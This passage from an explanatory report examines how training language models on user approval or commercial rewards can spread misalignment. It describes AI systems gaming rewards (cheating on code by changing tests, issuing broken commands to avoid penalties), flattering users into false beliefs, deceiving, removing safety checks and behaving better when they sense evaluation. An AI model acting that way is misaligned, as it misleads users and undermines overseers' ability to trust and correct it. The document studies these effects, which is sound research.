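| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
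| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more on social media. Altogether, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions are in the last row, where Llama attracted more readers and made up less.

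In the sales results, larger gains in sales did not consistently come with larger increases in misrepresentation. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with almost no gain in sales, while Llama gained the most and misrepresented products only slightly more often. Qwen's increase was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49.

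The abstract of El and Zou's 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, makes the tradeoff look neater than it is by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama under rejection fine-tuning, with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama under text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single model trained with a single method. The abstract also uses "increase in sales" to mean a higher win rate among simulated customers.

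The measure of disinformation counts only numbers that don't appear in the source, so it catches a post that raises a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 but would miss an invented quotation. The measure of misrepresentation is broader and includes claims such as a trained model's description of a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Win rates improved again, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populism increased every time, while the other harms fell more often than they rose. The increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore seem to be the more reliable findings.

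The researchers showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants favoured the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers what appeals to real ones. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because nobody bought anything and the study didn't test whether false claims made the pitches attractive.

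The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim about silicone did not reduce the model's reward. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize false claims, and a shop could include that penalty in the reward by subtracting returns from purchases.

El and Zou call these results "emergent misalignment", but they tested for harm only on the tasks the models were trained on, not on unrelated ones. When they tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on the same tasks, OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data. Regulators similarly treat shopping and entertainment more leniently than politics.

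### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI fine-tunes its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and had added newer data. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

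Several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total score is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on approval exceeds one third. If two teams each made a change equivalent to adding 0.2 to that weight, the changes could pass when tested separately but fail when combined. OpenAI reports that its changes had looked beneficial individually. It hasn't published its actual weights, and it describes this explanation as an early assessment.

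OpenAI released the update after favourable A/B tests, although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

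This correction was much faster than those on social media, but it didn't come from retraining either. Employees noticed the fault in early reports and use, and they overrode the added reward signal by going back to an older model. A slightly milder fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Do real users approve of harmful replies?

OpenAI's account suggests that users sometimes reward agreement too much, but one update can't show how common this is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They used language models to classify the conversations so that no one had to read them.

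The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions they might regret. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed that family members, colleagues or the authorities were conspiring against the user. The most common cause was Claude flattering users by confirming what they already believed, and it rarely made things up outright.

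Although the rate is low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this daily. The risk also varies by topic. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since people who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. The automatic classifiers also make mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

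The team measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only where users appeared to have acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret in the same conversation. Users who had become convinced of a conspiracy had no reason to rate Claude poorly, unlike those who regretted sending an ex-partner a message it had written.

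This doesn't prove that the distortion caused the approval. People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical, and the researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. A warm tone might explain both the approval and the risk. The correlation may still be enough to cause problems in training, because a model rewarded with these ratings would learn from whatever the approved conversations had in common.

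Ratings appear less biased when a developer asks people to compare two replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of such comparisons. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who compared the replies | All claims | False moral or personal claims |
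|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable, since users who are right should be told so. The preference for endorsing false moral or personal claims, shown in the last column, is more worrying, but the results differ between collections. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured replies that endorsed such claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured replies that didn't. On this evidence, models don't inevitably learn flattery from human feedback. The researchers suggest that the result depends on who compares the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

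Sharma and colleagues reached a compatible result with a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to risky messages, the rate of distorting replies changed little. That is better than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a developer would want such a model to reduce the rate.

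Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect that arises after training. Placing a profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot can therefore become more sycophantic when given information about its customer, even if nobody changes its rewards.

### Learning from complaints

User data can also make models better. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on about 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. For feedback, they used only what users wrote next, not ratings such as hearts or thumbs.

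Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model that objection and asks how likely it would have been to write each word of the reply if it had known. The training signal for each word is

log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of "water" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic problem, the probabilities barely change, so training has almost no effect on the model.

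Most of the experiments used conversations that other researchers had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or gave similar feedback. The table shows the two Qwen models' scores before and after training.

| Model and conversations | Following instructions | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
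| Qwen3-4B, selected | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

When trained on selected conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five main tests, which included general chat, creative writing and knowledge. Maths and coding scores fell slightly with the smaller model and with the random conversations. So training on ordinary user data sometimes improves a model without any measured loss.

None of these tests measured sycophancy, so the models may also have become more agreeable. In simulations, the method adapted a model to one user's preferred style so well that its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. This is useful if the user wants short answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour in the same way, because the method doesn't distinguish good requests from bad ones.

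### When can a model learn safely from its users?

A complaint about format is reliable because the user can see the fault. In the booking test, users couldn't see the error, so their thanks were not evidence that the booking was right. Kongsilp (2026) studied this difference directly in *Learning through Discernment*, using small models that worked for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well.

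In one experiment, a separate model read customers' reactions to decide which of an agent's attempts had succeeded. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. The model read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

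In a simulated shop, customers knew whether they had received the right product, but some were polite about mistakes. One version of the reaction-reading model counted polite resignation as success and ruined three of five agents. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five agents stayed close to the performance of agents trained on true outcomes, but the advantage had faded by day 60 because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the more failures an agent had learned from, the worse it ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

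These models were tiny and the customers were simulated, but the distinction also fits the larger studies. A person who asks for one word and gets four can tell that the model failed. But El and Zou's buyers couldn't check a pitch against the product, and a Claude user who believes in a conspiracy can't tell that Claude is wrong to confirm it, so their approval depends on how the reply felt.

Training on users' reactions can go wrong even when users can check the result, if the company converts those reactions into rewards carelessly. Programmers usually find out quickly whether code works. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, turns its users' behaviour into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, the assistant's edits survived 2.3% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell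 by 3.1%. But the model also learned to issue broken commands, which avoided the negative reward for a bad edit, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions.

If a hard edit would earn −0.2 on average and a broken command earns nothing, the model scores higher by issuing the broken command. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked about half as many questions as before, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Both models exploited a difference between the reward and what users wanted, which engineers could detect by counting broken commands or goodbyes.

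Flattery and false reassurance are harder to count, and their effects take longer to appear. Cursor can measure something close to the true effect of an edit within its five-hour training cycle, because programmers usually delete bad code soon after they get it. Someone whose chatbot agrees that their colleagues are spying on them may take months to discover the mistake, and by then their thumbs-up will already have been used in the next round of training.

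## Does a habit learned on harmless tasks spread to serious ones?

If a film recommender learns a bad habit, only its film recommendations suffer. But one language model may sell shoes, write a bank's code and advise a ministry, all with the same parameters. If training on shoppers taught the model to be slightly misleading, it might mislead the ministry too.

A habit can spread from harmless tasks to serious ones only if the same training affects the models used for both. A shop that fine-tunes its own copy of a model doesn't change the copy a ministry uses. But when a developer trains its general model on users' ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the change reaches everyone who uses that model, including people who use it for work.

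Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

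### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The best-known explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, careers and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on right answers to the same questions did not.

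The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many patterns, called features, some of which people can interpret. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

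Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, so the model also shows that character's other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model is 99.9% careful adviser and 0.1% reckless adviser. The careful adviser would give a certain kind of bad answer 1% of the time, and the reckless one 50%. Each bad answer in the training data then multiplies the reckless adviser's odds by 50.

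| Bad answers in training | Weight on the reckless adviser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 99% |

Real training is more gradual, and it can also teach the careful adviser a single bad habit without strengthening the reckless one. But the calculation suggests checking commercial training for text that a dishonest shop assistant would be more likely to write than an honest one. If both would be equally likely to write a cheerful pitch, training on cheerful pitches should leave the balance between them unchanged. A pitch that invents a watch's material is much more typical of the dishonest assistant, so training on it should shift the balance toward dishonesty.

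A model can become misaligned without being trained on bad examples. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, a higher reward for inaccurate answers. It became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

### Cheating on code

Many companies could encourage reward hacking by accident, though few would deliberately reward wrong answers. Wang and colleagues studied the effects of reward hacking using programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the code works.

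The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating, such as changing the tests, skipping them or writing the expected answers into the program. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat by itself, because the software grading it didn't detect its changes to the tests. By the end of training, this model tried to cheat about 80% of the time.

Both models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, which looks for malice and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. But they did worse than comparison models on other tests:

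- They were more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have.
- They were more likely to remove safety checks from a system when this made it more efficient.
- GPT-4o, but not o3-mini, also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

This result is probably a better guide to consumer products than the model that called for human eradication, because flawed rewards are common in commerce, unlike deliberately insecure code. A developer who ran only the main test would have passed both models. The toxic persona feature gave some warning, since it was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its comparison model.

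### From careers advice to chest pain

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (September 2026) used Wang and colleagues' wrong answers about cars, careers and education, subjects in which one bad answer usually does little damage. For each subject, they fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples. One example was advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random.

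The researchers then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned, whichever of the three subjects the model had trained on. Models from the Qwen and Llama families also got worse, by varying amounts.

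Questions about safety and harm drew misaligned answers most often. They included what to do about a pan of burning oil, a child who may have swallowed a button battery, and chest pressure that has lasted half an hour. Questions about relationships and about the model's opinions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, drew misaligned answers less often.

These safety questions ask for advice, as the training questions did, so the model may have learned to give bad advice in general without acquiring a malicious character. Either way, training on mistaken career advice led it to give mistaken advice about emergencies, which could harm a patient.

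A random 5% of the careers data, about 300 answers, was enough to produce slightly more misalignment than the full set. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to be more influential, but Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain why some examples had more influence than others. A company that wanted to clean its data would not know exactly which examples to remove.

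In these experiments, however, all the training answers were bad. Customers' ratings would usually reward bad answers only some of the time. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong health advice with correct advice, they saw broad misalignment once about 25% of the answers were wrong. With code, they saw it once about 75% of the answers were insecure.

Other measures suggest that smaller amounts of bad data can matter. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed 1% of bad medical answers into ordinary training data and found that one small model's honesty score fell by 25% and another model's by 8%. No single percentage seems safe for every model and every kind of harm.

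### How far does the habit travel?

An August 2026 paper argues that the spread is neither mysterious nor unlimited. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the fact that a language model turns every prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that it processes in similar ways. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 real user prompts was from the average training prompt:

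distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the distance grows as a prompt becomes less like the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another model score the harmfulness of their replies to the 822 prompts. Replies tended to be less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The same models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07).

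The relationship is probably weaker for any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. They tested fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning, which a company would usually use to train on clicks or purchases.

The form of the data mattered as well as its subject. When the researchers presented the same bad content as code instead of advice, it produced about half as much misalignment on the usual test questions, which are conversational.

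Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the "evil persona" explanation. For comparison, they told untrained models to act evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and harmfulness. But that average includes +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, and the second correlation is as strong as the same model's after harmful training. The two explanations may also be compatible, since training could strengthen a character mainly in conversations that resemble the training data.

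For a model trained to sell, the distance result is only partly reassuring. "Which watch should I buy?" and "Which painkiller should I take?" are both requests for a recommendation, so a model may process them in similar ways. A request to fix a bank's payment software is probably further from both. If so, a habit learned from selling would spread more easily to medical advice than to work on banking software. Li and colleagues didn't include shopping, but a developer could measure these distances before training a model on sales.

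### Good habits spread too

If narrow training can bring out a bad character, it should also be able to strengthen a good one. OpenAI tested this in June 2026 (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*) by training two models on identical data for 95% of the computing time. For the remaining 5%, one model continued standard training, while the other had conversations about health and was rewarded for beneficial behaviour, such as being truthful and avoiding unnecessary risks.

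The model with health training did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. The largest reported gain was in programming, on impossible tasks that test whether a model cheats. It scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.14 for the other model.

In a comparison more relevant to commerce, the researchers trained two models on the same conversations from many subjects, rewarding one for beneficial behaviour and the other for general helpfulness and following instructions. The first improved significantly on seven of ten tests, and the second on none, a difference that must have come from the reward. A developer therefore can't assume that making a model more helpful to customers will automatically lead to good conduct elsewhere.

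After beneficial training on many subjects, the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, an increase a shop would notice. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, however, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only the questions that both models had answered.

Such training might also protect a model that a shop later fine-tunes. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and measured their general alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.08 for a model with beneficial training and by 0.36 for a comparison model. The comparison model had not yet been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary training might have given some of the same protection.

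### The closest tests of commercial training

Most of these experiments trained models on deliberately bad or good examples, or with rewards designed to encourage bad or good behaviour. None trained a model to sell things or hold people's attention. Rewarding a model for sales, by contrast, reinforces whatever behaviour produces them. Studies that did reward winning over customers or readers, such as El and Zou's, tested for harm on the same tasks the models had trained on. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a commercial reward and then measured its conduct in medicine, government or other consequential work.

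Some studies come close to testing this. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' ratings in four settings (therapy, booking, personal advice and politics) and found that habits often spread between them. The sycophancy tests that had missed the harm to a vulnerable 2% of users often showed no change even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, and a test for toxic language also showed no change.

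Hu and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They had a small Llama model act as a therapist for simulated users, who rated their satisfaction. Some users were "biased", meaning they would welcome harmful replies. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 10,000 highest-rated of about 20,000 conversations, then measured deception on a test unrelated to therapy.

| Training | Deception rate |
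|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| No biased users | 27.9% |
| 10% biased users | 30.5% |
| 20% biased users | 28.8% |
| 50% biased users | 33.5% |
| All users biased | 36.5% |

The evidence is weak for the finding Hu and colleagues emphasize, that deception increased even when only 10% of users were biased. The percentages imply that the test had only about 180 questions, so the difference between the second and third rows is about five answers, and the rate was lower when 20% of users were biased than when 10% were. The increase when half or all of the users were biased is harder to attribute to chance, but those proportions are less realistic, and the setting was therapy rather than commerce.

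Training a model to sell can also remove a skill it needs for other tasks. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations, as a company might do to build a sales or fundraising assistant. When other AI agents then tried to talk the model out of money it had been given, it gave away 83.5%, compared with 12.4% before the fine-tuning. The model had always played the persuader in training, so it had seen almost no examples of turning down a request. An agent with this weakness would be a poor choice to manage a ministry's contracts, even though nothing in the result suggests malice.

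*Emergent Persuasion*, a 2025 study of another small Qwen model, found that fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text made the model more likely to persuade people unprompted, including on harmful topics.

The best evidence against such habits spreading comes from a study of flattery. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned several models to be sycophantic. The models' scores on measures of misalignment, which covered false beliefs, harmful requests and lying, rose by less than 5 percentage points. Flattery may therefore spread to other bad behavior much less than bad advice does. But an increase of a few points could still matter in a hospital, and these models learned from examples of agreement rather than from customers' reactions.

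### An experiment that would settle it

A good experiment would start with one model and train several versions that differ only in their reward.

| Version | Further training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Sales conversations, with a reward for purchases or return visits | Measures the effect of a realistic commercial reward |
| Accurate | The same conversations, with a reward for correct and suitable advice | Separates the effect of the reward from that of talking about products |
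| Untouched | None | Shows what the model did before |
| Bad advice | Deliberately wrong product advice | Checks that the tests can detect a spreading habit |

The researchers would then give every version the same serious tasks, such as advising on symptoms, reviewing code for security and briefing a minister on a contract. If the commercial version behaved worse than the accurate one, the reward would be the cause. If only the bad-advice version got worse, that would be evidence that the effect of ordinary commercial training does not spread to serious tasks.

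Domingues and colleagues have built a benchmark that provides much of what is needed to measure this spread. It has 3,202 questions on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. It leaves out questions that overlap with the training subject, and it measures ability separately so that a model isn't counted as misaligned when it has only become less competent. They found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single total score would not be enough.

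The number of questions matters because the effect may be small. Suppose commercial training raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 3%. Researchers would need about 3,800 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. Ten answers to each of 44 questions would be too few. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

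Some of the test tasks should not look like tests. Baek and colleagues found that their sycophantic models became better at noticing signs of evaluation, so a model trained to please customers might behave better when it detects a test. Using requests from real users, with private details removed, would reduce this problem. The researchers should also rank the tasks by how similar they are to the sales conversations. If harm declined steadily as the tasks became less similar, developers could predict which tasks were at risk; otherwise, they would have to check every task.

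The expensive part of testing this is training on real customers, and Meta has already done something similar by training three chatbots with different weights on users' heart reactions. Hearts are different from purchases, and the training also rewarded safety. Still, Meta could ask all three chatbots about chest pain, insecure code and a doubtful government contract, and compare their answers.

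## What do companies carry over from consumer products?

Carry-over occurs when behaviour, metrics or methods formed in consumer products reappear in systems used for consequential work. It can happen through a company's practices even if it doesn't happen through its model. For example, a company may sell one chatbot to both shoppers and hospitals, and use the same staff, metrics and launch procedures to choose the next version for both. Carry-over may be easier to find in companies than in models, because employees can describe what changed. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which was a research laboratory before it had a consumer product.

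### Return visits at OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this change in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial and that some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used it.

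By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI was then choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH flattered users and did too much to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI still released HH, the sycophantic update that it withdrew within days.

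OpenAI's own account differs on how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may describe the same unease, since flattery is partly a matter of tone. In both, OpenAI decided to launch based on the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The investigation also makes the correction look less complete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called too sycophantic. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. Milder sycophancy therefore lasted for months after Altman had acknowledged it, although the kind that angered vocal users was gone within days.

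Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show that the return-visit metric caused any of the crises, because some of the chatbot's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but the result is still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

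OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But a return visit shows only that the user expected to gain something, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

OpenAI kept using the metric after the April episode. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. One of the accompanying goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is a documented case of a consumer metric carrying over to a company whose models also do consequential work, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to reach the goal.

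### Staff from Meta

In 2025 The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees among OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff. One was Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook, who joined that summer to run OpenAI's consumer and business products. She told staff that she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta, but that did not reassure everyone. Other Meta veterans led marketing, recruiting and the technology behind the applications, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*. In March 2026 OpenAI hired David Dugan, a former Meta vice-president, for its advertising business, The Keyword reports.

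These people did not necessarily bring Facebook's methods with them. OpenAI began tracking return visits more than two years before Simo arrived, under a product head who came from other companies. About a quarter of OpenAI's hires have come from Google, more than from any other company, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*.

People can also carry over what they learned from a previous employer's mistakes. Fortune (2025) reports that Simo made mental health one of her first initiatives at OpenAI and said she saw the need as soon as she looked at the field. Counting former Meta staff can't show whether they brought Meta's practices with them or lessons from its mistakes, so we need evidence about particular decisions.

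### Adverts below the answers

Advertising is a clearer case, because OpenAI describes the methods itself. In 2024 Altman called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). The company then burned through about $8 billion in 2025, according to an estimate in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026). It began testing adverts in the United States in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and its advertising business grew quickly.

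| Date in 2026 | Advertisers | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Several hundred | About $100 million |
| Late August | 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 21 October | More than 100,000 | Not given |

The March figures come from The Keyword, the August revenue from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the number of advertisers from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The October figure comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which reports that the chatbot reaches more than 1.2 billion people a week and carries ads in 89 countries. Google and Microsoft also place ads in their AI products, while Perplexity, an AI search company, has stopped doing so, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026).

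ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that a separate system matches adverts to the conversation and, if the user allows it, to other information from their use of ChatGPT. Advertisers then compete in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

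Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, while a grocer bids $3 and has a 2% chance. Multiplying each bid by its chance of a click gives scores of 0.05 and 0.06, so the grocer wins and pays 0.05/0.02 = $2.50 for a click. Advertisers can also have the system aim for purchases instead of clicks. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for such outcomes, and many shops report sales back to OpenAI through tracking software on their websites. Shops can also supply feeds of their products. Much the same system ranks posts and products elsewhere, using a browsing history instead of a conversation.

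OpenAI has set limits on advertising in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo promised that adverts would not influence answers, that the company would label them and keep them separate, and that advertisers would not see conversations. OpenAI shows no adverts to business customers or to accounts it believes belong to children. During the test, it also kept adverts away from topics such as health and politics. The company added that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which SpaceDaily took as a reference to Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

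These are stronger limits than most feeds have. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't define those measures. PPC Land cited reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content in their answers, which the January promise ruled out.

Advertising could still affect the answers indirectly. Suppose OpenAI tests two models that give equally good advice, but people planning a purchase send 12 messages to one and 10 to the other. The first model offers up to 20% more places to show an advert. If revenue helped decide which model to launch, advertising would shape the answers even if no advertiser influenced any of them. The promise about time spent should prevent this choice, but it doesn't mention return visits or daily users. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has chosen a model for its advertising revenue, so this indirect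 effect remains an inference.

Outsiders could check part of the promise. Asking the same questions on a free and a paid account would show whether adverts changed the free account's answers, but not whether training had biased a model that both accounts share. A better test would be to record how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after it starts advertising, and compare the change with that for similar brands that never advertise.

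Adverts may also become harder to tell apart from answers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a new visual format that shows adverts while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI has also said that users may soon be able to ask an advert questions before buying. A shopper who did so would get answers written on a seller's behalf, in the same window as answers that OpenAI promises are independent.

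### Could recommenders teach safer methods?

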